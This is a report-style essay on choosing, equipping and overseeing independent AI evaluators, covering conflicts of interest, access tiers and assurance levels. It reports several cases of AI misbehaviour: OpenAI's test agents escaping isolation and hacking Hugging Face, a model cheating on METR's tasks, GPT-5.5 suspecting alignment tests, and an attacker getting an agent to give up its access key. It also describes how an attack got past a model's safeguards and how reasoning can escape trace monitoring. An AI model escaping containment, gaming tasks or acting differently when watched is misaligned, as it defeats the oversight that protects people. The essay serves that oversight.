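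The inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people, lost a panel member over a fairly distant financial tie. The government had appointed Benita Mehra, an engineer and former president of the Women's Engineering Society. The society had received about £71,000 from the Arconic Foundation, the charitable arm of the company that made the tower's cladding. The grant was for an unrelated event and did not go to Mehra personally, but she resigned in January 2020 after survivors objected. AI evaluators would find this standard hard to meet, because many work for organisations that depend on donors with a stake in AI.

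Commercial arbitrators have more graded rules. The International Bar Association, a worldwide lawyers' body, publishes guidelines on conflicts of interest, which it last revised in 2024. They aren't law, but arbitrators and courts often consult them. They sort common ties into four lists:

| List | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Non-waivable red | A director of one party; a significant financial interest in the outcome | The arbitrator cannot serve, even if everyone agrees |
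| Waivable red | Shares in a party that is privately held; earlier advice on the same dispute | The arbitrator can serve only if all parties know the facts and expressly agree |
| Orange | Work as a party's lawyer in the past three years; two or more appointments by the same party in that time; a public position on the case | The arbitrator must disclose the tie, and can serve if nobody objects in time |
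| Green | A published opinion on a general legal question; a trivial holding in a listed company | The arbitrator need not disclose it |

The entry on repeat appointments matters most for AI. An evaluator that tests each new model from the same developer would soon exceed two appointments in three years. The guidelines would not bar it, but the evaluator would have to tell everyone concerned how often the developer had hired it.

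### How conflicts affected votes on drugs

These rules are based on the assumption that ties change people's judgements. Researchers have measured this effect at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about the safety and effectiveness of drugs. By law, such committees must have a fair balance of viewpoints. Members may not take part in matters that affect their own finances unless the government grants a waiver, for instance because the need for their expertise outweighs the conflict of interest. The FDA must make these waivers public. Many of its committees also include an industry representative, who joins the discussion but does not vote.

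Peter Lurie and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest, yet only 1% of members stepped aside. Conflicts were weakly related to votes. In one pooled analysis, members with a conflict were about 10% more likely to favour the drug. When Lurie's team recounted the votes without anyone who had a conflict, the margins usually became less favourable to the drug, but the outcome did not change at any meeting.

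*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) covers 1,379 members and almost 16,000 votes at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011, enough for Genevieve Pham-Kanter to separate members with ties to a single company from members with ties to several. If a member's only ties were to the company whose drug was under review, the odds of a vote in its favour were 1.49 times those of a member with no ties. For members who served on that company's advisory board and on no competitor's, the odds were 4.97 times those of a member with no ties. If an untied member had an even chance of voting for the drug, the chance would be about 60% for the first group and 83% for the second. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with none, with an odds ratio of 1.16, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

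Neither study can show that the money caused the votes. A doctor may join a company's advisory board because she already thinks well of its drugs, and she would then vote the same way without the fee. The studies also leave out people the FDA had excluded, who presumably had larger conflicts. Still, somebody choosing a panel would want to know about an exclusive tie, whether it shaped the member's opinion or resulted from it.

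Lurie's reassuring finding that no outcome changed depends on the size of the committees. One biased vote rarely decides the outcome among a dozen members, but it could more easily do so on an AI evaluation team, which might have only three.

### A small field with many ties

AI safety is a young field, and much of the experience in it comes from working at a frontier developer. Developers pay their staff partly in shares, which former staff may be unable to sell. Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, wrote that she would have sold her OpenAI shares sooner but could do so only occasionally. OpenAI did not let her donate them or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. Koivula and Tlaie warn that other assessors may hold equity or receive bonuses that depend on a developer's financial performance.

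People also move between the field's funders, developers and evaluators. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving and later joined Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, used to work at Coefficient. Excluding everyone with such links would leave very few experienced candidates. The EU still requires the experts on its scientific panel for AI to be independent of AI providers, though someone with a shared funder or a friend at a developer could qualify.

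Political campaigning can also create a conflict of interest for evaluators. Leicht gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, a Californian AI safety researcher. He helped to draft SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest models, while he was involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost political support because of it. Opponents could point out that one of its drafters might profit from it, without having to show that the bill was badly written.

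The most widely read accusation so far came from the Substack writer Kevin Bass in September 2026. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes his claim that Anthropic's rising value helps pay for its evaluator, METR. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which could be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Bass says this wealth supports METR through the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and through Coefficient. Protos did not check the claim.

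Its last link is the weakest. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient appears among the supporters that METR names, though that list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose original donors can't be traced. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. Moskovitz says they are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. That doesn't fully answer the concern, because Lord Hoffmann was disqualified even though he gained nothing from Amnesty. But Moskovitz doesn't write METR's reports, and Bass would need to show that METR's staff depend on his money and know it. The concern is more serious for Epoch AI, which gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient.

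Critics accuse the field of two opposite biases. Bass thinks evaluators are too kind to Anthropic, which their supporters partly own. The Trump administration officials who distrusted reviewers' ideology feared the reviewers would be too harsh. An evaluator could have both biases, treating Anthropic gently and its competitors severely. Readers could check for this by comparing how an evaluator treats similar failures at different companies, provided it uses the same methods on each.

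The evaluators' main defence is that they know about these ties and manage them. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, and Apollo Research bars evaluators with a financial interest. Defenders also point out that financial regulators recruit from banks because they need people who understand banking, and that it is fairer to judge evaluators by their work than by their acquaintances. Former employees aren't always lenient, either. Daniel Kokotajlo and Heidy Khlaaf, who both used to work for OpenAI, criticised it or AI companies generally after the Hugging Face incident.

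Outsiders can't easily judge evaluators by their work, though, when the company under examination limits what evaluators can publish. They may have little to go on except the evaluators' careers, shareholdings and funders. The drug studies support a strict rule for excluding people who have financial ties only to the company under review. They didn't measure friendship, shared beliefs or shared donors, so the case for excluding people on those grounds is much weaker. Disclosure is a reasonable response to these looser ties, especially in a field with so few candidates.

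### Who investigated the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security firm CrowdStrike as an adviser and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research as third-party assessors. OpenAI had asked the two nonprofits to do the analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). No regulator or other outside body appointed them.

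The team had three members. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra were METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood was on contract to METR. By late November, METR listed Greenblatt among its technical staff, so the team was less mixed than the two affiliations suggest. Both organisations worry mainly about humans losing control of AI. Hugging Face, the victim, had nobody on the team.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. Six were close to questions METR had already published for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover.

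OpenAI did not pay the team but gave it free use of its models, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000. They used these credits for the investigation, which involved far more text than three people could read, so the credits were closer to research equipment than to payment. Even so, METR also relies on developers for such credits in its other work.

The investigators disclosed in a footnote that they had considered METR's need for good relations with companies, and that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their substantive conclusions. Publishing the note was honest, and it also makes the *Porter* test easy to apply, because an informed observer who read it would see a real possibility that these concerns had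 softened the report's wording.

The report has no section on the investigators' personal interests. METR's policy is to disclose conflicts that it could not resolve, so the omission may mean that there were none, but readers can't tell whether anyone checked. One sentence per investigator about shares, past jobs and pending offers at any AI company would have made this clear, even if every answer was "none".

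Some readers would not call the investigation independent. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed to METR's dependence on OpenAI's goodwill, but praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another thought the team was far too small.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in and supported publication, and that the collaboration set an important precedent, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, complained that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. His public criticism is some evidence that the people involved felt able to speak out despite needing good relations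 with the company.

In the same week as the report, one of the investigators also published a personal view, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, in which she called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. This is much less of a problem than Magill's press conference, because she spoke once the report was out, while his findings were still provisional when he spoke. It could become a problem if she joined a later investigation of OpenAI, since the company could reasonably ask whether she was still open to a milder conclusion.

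In November 2026 OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as assessors for its next round. In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the research team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Developers have good reason to check that outside researchers can keep secrets. But a right to approve every researcher is much broader than a right to object to someone for a stated security risk, and a developer can use it to quietly exclude a known critic.

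Goodfire could end up assessing repairs it had helped to make, because its platform is meant to help OpenAI debug unwanted behaviour and improve its models. The Sarbanes-Oxley restrictions on selling other services to audit clients exist partly to prevent auditors from assessing their own work.

### Five imagined candidates

Suppose that a panel is about to examine a developer's safeguards, and five people have applied.

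The first is a former employee who still owns $2 million of the developer's shares. If a critical report lowered the company's value by 1%, she would lose $20,000. She is automatically disqualified even if she would put her duty ahead of that money, as many people would. English courts disregard only interests too small to affect anyone, and resolve doubts in favour of stepping down. She should sell before she joins. If she can't, the panel could still question her as a witness or use her as an assessor. Pledging to donate 80% of the shares wouldn't be enough, because she would still have $400,000 at stake and might care about the charity's portion too. Once she has sold, her old job is an orange-list matter. She could serve after disclosing it, but she could never evaluate a system she helped build, or serve while bound by a promise not to criticise the company.

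An academic whose laboratory relies on free model credits has a weaker tie, because the credits do not depend on the result and he can't spend them on anything else. The strength of the tie depends on whether the developer can withdraw the credits and how badly that would hurt his research. If several developers supply him, he resembles the drug-committee members with ties to competing companies, who showed no clear bias, but he is closer to the group that did show bias if the developer under examination is his only supplier. He could serve if he published the value of the credits and the developer committed in advance to supplying them for a fixed period.

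A campaigner for a pause in AI development has no money at stake, but the Pinochet ruling excludes her if she helps to run the organisation whose complaint led to the evaluation. If she is only a member of a group that favours slower development, *Helow* suggests that she can serve. An intermediate case is a campaigner who has already said publicly that this developer's safeguards are a sham. An informed observer would doubt that she could change her mind, and would doubt the same of a lobbyist who had already called the safeguards excellent. The panel can still benefit from her criticisms by inviting her to submit questions.

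Testers from a government institute have a steady salary and don't need to win the developer's business, but their government may have a stake in the result. If it has bought the model or is seeking investment from the company, they should stand aside unless they have firm protection from ministers' instructions. They should also disclose any job offer from a developer. They may be less independent of other panel members than they seem. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, so panel members from those two organisations would be connected.

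The rival's engineer is probably the best qualified of the five on the technical questions, and the easiest to exclude. Her employer, and any shares she holds in it, would gain if the developer had to delay a release. She would also learn a competitor's secrets. Disclosure solves neither problem. She could still contribute in a role like that of the FDA's non-voting industry representative, but she should comment only on methods and on material that is already public. The developer would have little reason to object if she explained how her own company tests the same safeguard.

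### One panel or several evaluators

The choice of members also depends on how they will work together. A single neutral panel gives one answer, and one chair is responsible for it. This suits incident reconstruction, where people need an agreed account of events. But whether people trust the panel depends on who appoints it. British ministers choose inquiry panels even when the government's own conduct is at issue, and the public tolerates this partly because the chair is often a judge with a reputation for independence. AI has no appointing body whose choices would be similarly accepted. The Trump administration distrusts many of the experts, and many of the experts would distrust a panel it picked.

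Arbitration avoids the need for a trusted appointing body. Typically each side names one member, and those two or an outside institution choose the chair. Both sides then have someone on the panel who will make sure it considers their case. But these members tend to favour the side that named them. The arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg reviewed about 150 investment cases in *Dissenting Opinions by Party-Appointed Arbitrators in Investment Arbitration* (2010). He found 34 dissents by party-appointed arbitrators, practically all in favour of the party that had appointed them. The chair often has the deciding vote.

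Unlike a dispute between two companies, an AI evaluation also has no clear second party, because the people at risk from an unsafe model have no agreed representative. A safety campaign could name a panel member, but many people would say it did not speak for them. Hugging Face could have named one in the July incident, because there was an identifiable victim. For routine testing before a release, a regulator or legislature would be a better choice than any campaign group to appoint the second member.

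Counting members from each camp might not produce good judgement. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues for independent thinkers who can understand opposing views, rather than a perfectly balanced panel. Forum AI also names its experts because it expects well-known people to protect reputations they have spent decades building. It is promoting its own service, and its reasoning holds only if a lenient report would damage an expert's reputation. Experts who hope to work with developers may benefit from being seen as easy to work with. The names are still worth publishing because outsiders cannot check an anonymous panel for conflicts of interest.

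In its letter, the Evaluator Forum prefers several separate organisations that can disagree in public. This might catch more problems. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their errors are unrelated. All three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. If the same three sat on one panel and decided by majority, the panel would miss it whenever two or more did, which is 21.6% of the time.

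Separate evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, at least one will do so 27.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the panel that decides by majority vote. This suggests using separate evaluators to search for dangers before a release, when a false alarm may add only a few days of testing. A single panel is better for deciding whether a company broke its promises, because a mistaken accusation does more harm.

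Adding evaluators helps less when they share the same training, funders or former employers, because they will tend to miss the same things. It helps even less if one developer picks them all and approves their staff, as OpenAI did with many of the people in its November round. Four evaluators that OpenAI chose are better than one, but they would be a stronger check if someone else had picked at least one of them.

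## How much must evaluators be allowed to see?

Even well-chosen evaluators can judge only what the developer lets them examine. Poor access hardly matters if they find a dangerous ability anyway, but if they find nothing, it leaves unclear whether the model is harmless or the evaluators lacked the time, tools or information to find the danger.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and two evaluators test it. If the model has this ability, the first evaluator, with a few days and an ordinary chat window, would find it 30% of the time. The second, with a month and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, would find it 90% of the time. Neither ever raises a false alarm.

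Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability. The first evaluator would miss 140 of them and correctly clear the 800 harmless ones, so about 15% of the models it cleared would be dangerous. The second would miss only 20, or about 2% of the models it cleared. Both could truthfully report that they found no evidence of the ability, but the first evaluator's report would lower the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 15%.

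Rare behaviour is hard to catch even with good tools. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 500 attempts has a 61% chance of never seeing it. It takes about 3,000 attempts to cut that chance to 5%. If a million users each made one attempt, it would happen about 1,000 times.

More attempts help only if the test gives the model a fair chance to succeed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how much results depend on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. Results also depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) the model can use. When UK AISI raised this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the result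 was a lower bound on what the model could do.

Evaluators can also misread a result if they see only the final score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it understood that high scores might block its release. The model answered almost everything correctly. But Apollo could also read its reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers, and 52% of them showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison runs. The score alone would have looked reassuring, but Apollo Research (2026) warns that models sometimes act differently when they suspect a test, which makes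 good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

### Three kinds of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary for describing access, which evaluators and developers had lacked. It separates access to the model, information about the model and time to test it.

Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but can't look inside it. This can still be much better than using the public product, because the developer may switch off safety filters, reveal the reasoning traces or supply a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests.

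Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and lets evaluators train it further on their own data. They may also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. Evaluators can use these to find that a harmful answer is unlikely but possible, without trying thousands of times to produce it. White-box access lets evaluators inspect and alter the model's internal states, which can uncover abilities that questioning alone would not reveal. Developers can provide much of this access through an interface, so the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) need not leave their servers.

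A developer can tell evaluators a little or a lot about each of four subjects: the training data, the way it sets up the released product, its internal test results and its safeguards. For internal tests, the least it can offer is a bare statement about what they showed. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. With full disclosure, METR could have read the internal reports and checked.

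Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. But during a longer test before release, the developer may keep changing the model and then release a version that nobody outside has tested.

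The taxonomy combines model access and information into three levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

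These labels would quickly show a reader how much a clean result is worth. They could also mislead, because an evaluator could have white-box access for four days and too little time to use it. A report should therefore give the number of days as well as the access level.

Charnock and colleagues based the three access levels on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts. They didn't run the same evaluation at all three levels, so their work doesn't show how many dangers evaluators would find at AL3 but miss at AL1. The individual studies they cite do support the view that more access helps evaluators find more dangers, especially hidden behaviour that they can bring out by altering the model.

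### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator with full access to a model must still trust the developer on many points. The company might release a different model, switch off a filter or ignore its own safety rules. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of AVERI and colleagues, addresses this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company and how much it has to take on trust.

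An invented example makes the differences clearer. Suppose a developer claims that its filters block requests for help with pathogens.

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and mainly judges a particular system. It could conclude that the filters it tested blocked most of its attempts, if the company described the system accurately.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. It could check internal records to see whether staff had kept the filters running, and whether another product lacked them.
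- AAL-3 would leave fewer assumptions unchecked and take in the company's systems, procedures and risks more fully. The auditor could say with much more confidence that the protection worked throughout the company.
- At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter, such as a specially prepared system that only the auditor ever saw.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally possible. This is a serious gap in Amodei's plan for countries to coordinate a slowdown, because rival governments would presumably want to rule out deception before relying on each other's promises.

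A conclusion at any level can also go out of date, because a developer may change a model or its surrounding software within days of an audit. The paper therefore proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when they no longer do. Auditors would need some continuing access to know when that happens. An evaluator who leaves on the release date can't notice later changes, which is one of the better arguments for embedding evaluators.

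### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic now has the most developed arrangement for embedded evaluators, though it gave few details when it announced its deal with Accenture in September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators should be able to observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledged that there were not yet standards for what evaluators should see.

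The company filled in some of this on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this material to evaluators and let them report their evidence and conclusions. It is developing three tiers, which Reuters describes as follows:

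| Tier | What evaluators see | Publication | Known member |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Access close to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

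SecureBio has a much smaller job, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Starting small is reasonable with an evaluator the company doesn't know, but it also lets the company see how critical SecureBio is before deciding whether to expand its role. Published criteria for that decision would reduce this concern. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage and involve more limited access. It is also talking to Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents hacked in July.

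METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the model itself). UA.News instead lists these as things that Anthropic may have removed from METR's reports. The difference matters because METR can take account of information it has seen but can't publish, rather than having to guess.

The Evaluator Forum's letter also allows customer data to stay closed to evaluators. There is a good case for this, since customers never agreed to have strangers read their conversations. But METR will find it harder to check how often people misuse Claude unless Anthropic supplies suitable summaries.

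Keeping the architecture completely secret is harder to justify. Evaluators rely on reasoning traces, as Apollo did with GPT-5.5, and a new design could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR would want to know about such a change even if it never needed the rest of the design. Anthropic could answer specific questions about such changes without disclosing the whole design.

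METR's position resembles AAL-2 as *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it. METR has a great deal of non-public information and can examine the company as well as its models, but it still has to trust some of what the company tells it.

An early result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It is what METR calls a "high-access" assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Nobody could judge that confidently by testing public products.

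However, readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The access made METR much better informed, but outside experts who might interpret the evidence differently have little to work with.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointed out that employee-level access comes with an employee's reading load. A small team could spend most of its time keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports while trying to design its own tests. Krell's firm sells security services, but the arithmetic supports his point. If 2,000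 internal documents a week touched on safety, each of the six would have to read about 333, or eight an hour over a 40-hour week, leaving no time for anything else.

METR can narrow the work by choosing a few questions, as it did in November, but it needs to choose them itself. If Anthropic chose them, it could steer six busy people away from a problem without denying them access to anything.

### What OpenAI and the others have offered

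OpenAI had already given evaluators access to some of its material before September. It says METR and Apollo Research have been able to read reasoning traces in its evaluations since GPT-5. In May 2026 it said it was also advising evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from its models. It asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its coding agent, so that poor tools don't lead them to underestimate a model.

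This help is useful, but it gives the developer some influence over the method. An evaluator that followed only OpenAI's advice might miss an attack OpenAI hadn't thought of. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build their own harness and found a single attack pattern that got harmful answers to all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided.

Altman's promise to embed evaluators goes well beyond sharing traces. OpenAI had not yet presented its plan when Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* described the METR deal in October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI wants developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing starts. That is sensible for a single evaluation, but an embedded evaluator needs to follow up on things nobody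 expected when writing the agreement. The July investigation was limited in this way because OpenAI chose the dates it covered.

OpenAI named the four assessors for its next round in November, but that does not settle how much each of them may see. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord, but none of the accord's four layers requires a particular level of access. A company could therefore meet its December deadline by hiring an auditor and giving it little more than a chat window.

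### Why developers hold things back

Developers worry most about their competitors. Evaluators may work with several developers, and Reuters reports that the companies fear embedded staff could carry trade secrets to a rival. An evaluator who has watched one company solve a training problem may reveal the solution to the next just by asking a well-informed question. The measures under discussion include company minders and a ban on working inside two developers at once. The ban would protect secrets, but it would require more evaluators, who are scarce, and make companies harder to compare.

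Secrecy has a safety argument as well as a commercial one. Anthropic said its redactions in November were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers. If faster progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. But the same information may be the best evidence of how fast the company itself is moving, and a company about to sell shares has a financial reason to call something dangerous to publish.

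Deeper model access creates risks. Evaluators can use log-probabilities to work out undisclosed details of a model's size and design. A helpful-only model would assist a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack, and notes on how to get past a safety filter would be valuable to criminals. Supervising this access also takes up the developer's staff time, often just before a release.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, including temporary accounts, logs of every file opened and reading rooms on the company's premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, or using AI to summarise it. An AI summary would need checking, especially if the developer's own model wrote it.

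Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model on them, which was the concern about FrontierMath. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore argues for protecting both sides. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can run the evaluator's test on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. Enclaves and similar tools still need to become more efficient and easier to run before they can handle large models routinely.

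### METR's two security incidents

An honest evaluator can still lose secrets to a hacker. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that year in which outsiders attacked its systems.

The first incident began in March. A METR researcher had put an AI-written app on a personal cloud server, and a flaw silently switched off the login. An attacker found the server and asked the AI agent running on it for its access key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 of credits on publicly available models. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of text and produce many strange errors. The credits were also free, so there was no bill to alert anyone.

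In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get into unreleased models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. At the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was meant to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR's evidence indicates that the attackers had reached the same entry point but had not discovered how to exploit it.

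METR sorts company data into four categories of increasing sensitivity: published results; unpublished work on public models; data and keys for private models; and secrets such as architecture, training methods and release dates. It keeps the two most sensitive categories behind information barriers. A broader confidentiality policy that METR (2026) described in February uses six levels, from public to "internally siloed".

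The barriers worked in March because the researcher on the hacked server had no sensitive access. In May the barriers had already failed, and METR was partly lucky that a friendly researcher found the hole. Developers can fairly cite the May failure when they refuse to send their most sensitive data to an outside organisation. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and added spending alerts where it can.

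Embedding evaluators at the developer can reduce the risk of leaks from the evaluator's servers. METR's six employees at Anthropic use the company's hardware, so much of what they read can stay on Anthropic's systems. They could still tell someone what they remember, which a better firewall would not prevent. A developer with serious worries about an evaluator's servers has a reason to offer more access on its own premises rather than less access overall.

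### What bank examiners show about living inside the company

Anthropic still uses Amodei's comparison with the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but examiners have much stronger powers than METR. The law entitles them to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They read customers' loan files, and banks can show them privileged documents without giving up the privilege against anyone else. If they find a serious problem, their agency can order changes or impose fines.

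METR can't compel Anthropic to do any of this, and bank examiners can see two of the three things closed to METR. But METR can publish, while examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, so the public usually learns little about what examiners found.

Even with all their access, examiners missed much of what led to the 2008 financial crisis. William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim interviewed staff and reported in 2009 that they deferred too much to the banks, were often afraid to speak up, and weakened their warnings in the search for consensus. One person told him they had seen the capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge the prevailing view, even if they were disruptive.

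Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed as an examiner in 2011 and worked on Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. Some recordings concerned a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that her superior considered legal but shady. After the examiners questioned Goldman about it, a colleague suggested telling the bank not to take their curiosity as criticism, so as not to discourage it from disclosing such deals in future.

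The Fed dismissed Segarra after about seven months. She said it was for refusing to change a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy, which the Fed denied. A court threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right. Her recordings come from one team and she chose when to record, so they can't establish how common such deference was, but they fit what Beim had heard from other staff before Segarra arrived.

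The colleague's worry is much like the one Wijk and colleagues disclosed in August, that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. The worry is more understandable at METR because the Fed, unlike METR, could have demanded the information anyway. The six METR employees also share an office with people who are probably likeable and sincere about safety, and who know more about Anthropic's systems than they do. This helps them learn what is going on, but it could also lead them to see every problem as the company does.

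American bank regulators rotate examiners between banks, and the law bars those who have led a bank's supervision from taking a job there for a year. METR could adopt both rules, though rotation would be difficult with so few qualified people. An easier safeguard would be to have METR staff who have never worked at Anthropic challenge the embedded team's conclusions before publication. They would need to see the evidence, but METR's information barriers are meant to keep the most sensitive evidence from most of its staff. Anthropic could solve this by clearing one or two reviewers to read the material on its premises without joining the embedded team.

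## Who may watch the evaluation?

METR's six employees at Anthropic can see a great deal, but outsiders learn what they did with that access only from METR's reports, after Anthropic's redactions. Courts, weapons inspectors and sports bodies partly deal with this problem by admitting observers. There are four main kinds, each meant to prevent something different:

- The public and reporters make it harder for evaluators to cut corners or go easy on a company.
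- Representatives of affected groups, such as the victims of an incident, can object if an evaluation ignores the harm done to them.
- Outside experts and other governments can catch technical mistakes that the public would miss. They can also assure people who distrust the evaluators that the work was done properly.
- The evaluated company's own staff can watch for mishandled evidence, and for evaluators who exceed their remit or take secrets with them.

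Affected groups are the easiest observers to overlook. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. An observer who arrives when testing starts can do little about this, because somebody has already decided what to test.

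### How British inquiries limit the public's access

British public inquiries are open by default. Section 18 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* requires the chair to take reasonable steps to let the public and reporters attend hearings or follow them live, and see a record of the evidence. Broadcasting needs the chair's permission, and some chairs have allowed it only for certain stages, such as opening statements.

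Under section 19 of the UK's Inquiries Act 2005, a minister can issue a restriction notice, or the inquiry's chair a restriction order, to limit who attends or what anyone may publish. If no other law requires the restriction, the minister or chair must consider it necessary in the public interest or helpful to the inquiry's task. They must consider whether it would make it harder to calm public concern, and what harm it would avoid. Harm includes death, injury, damage to national security and the disclosure of commercially sensitive information. A company can therefore ask for secrecy, but the minister or chair decides whether to grant it.

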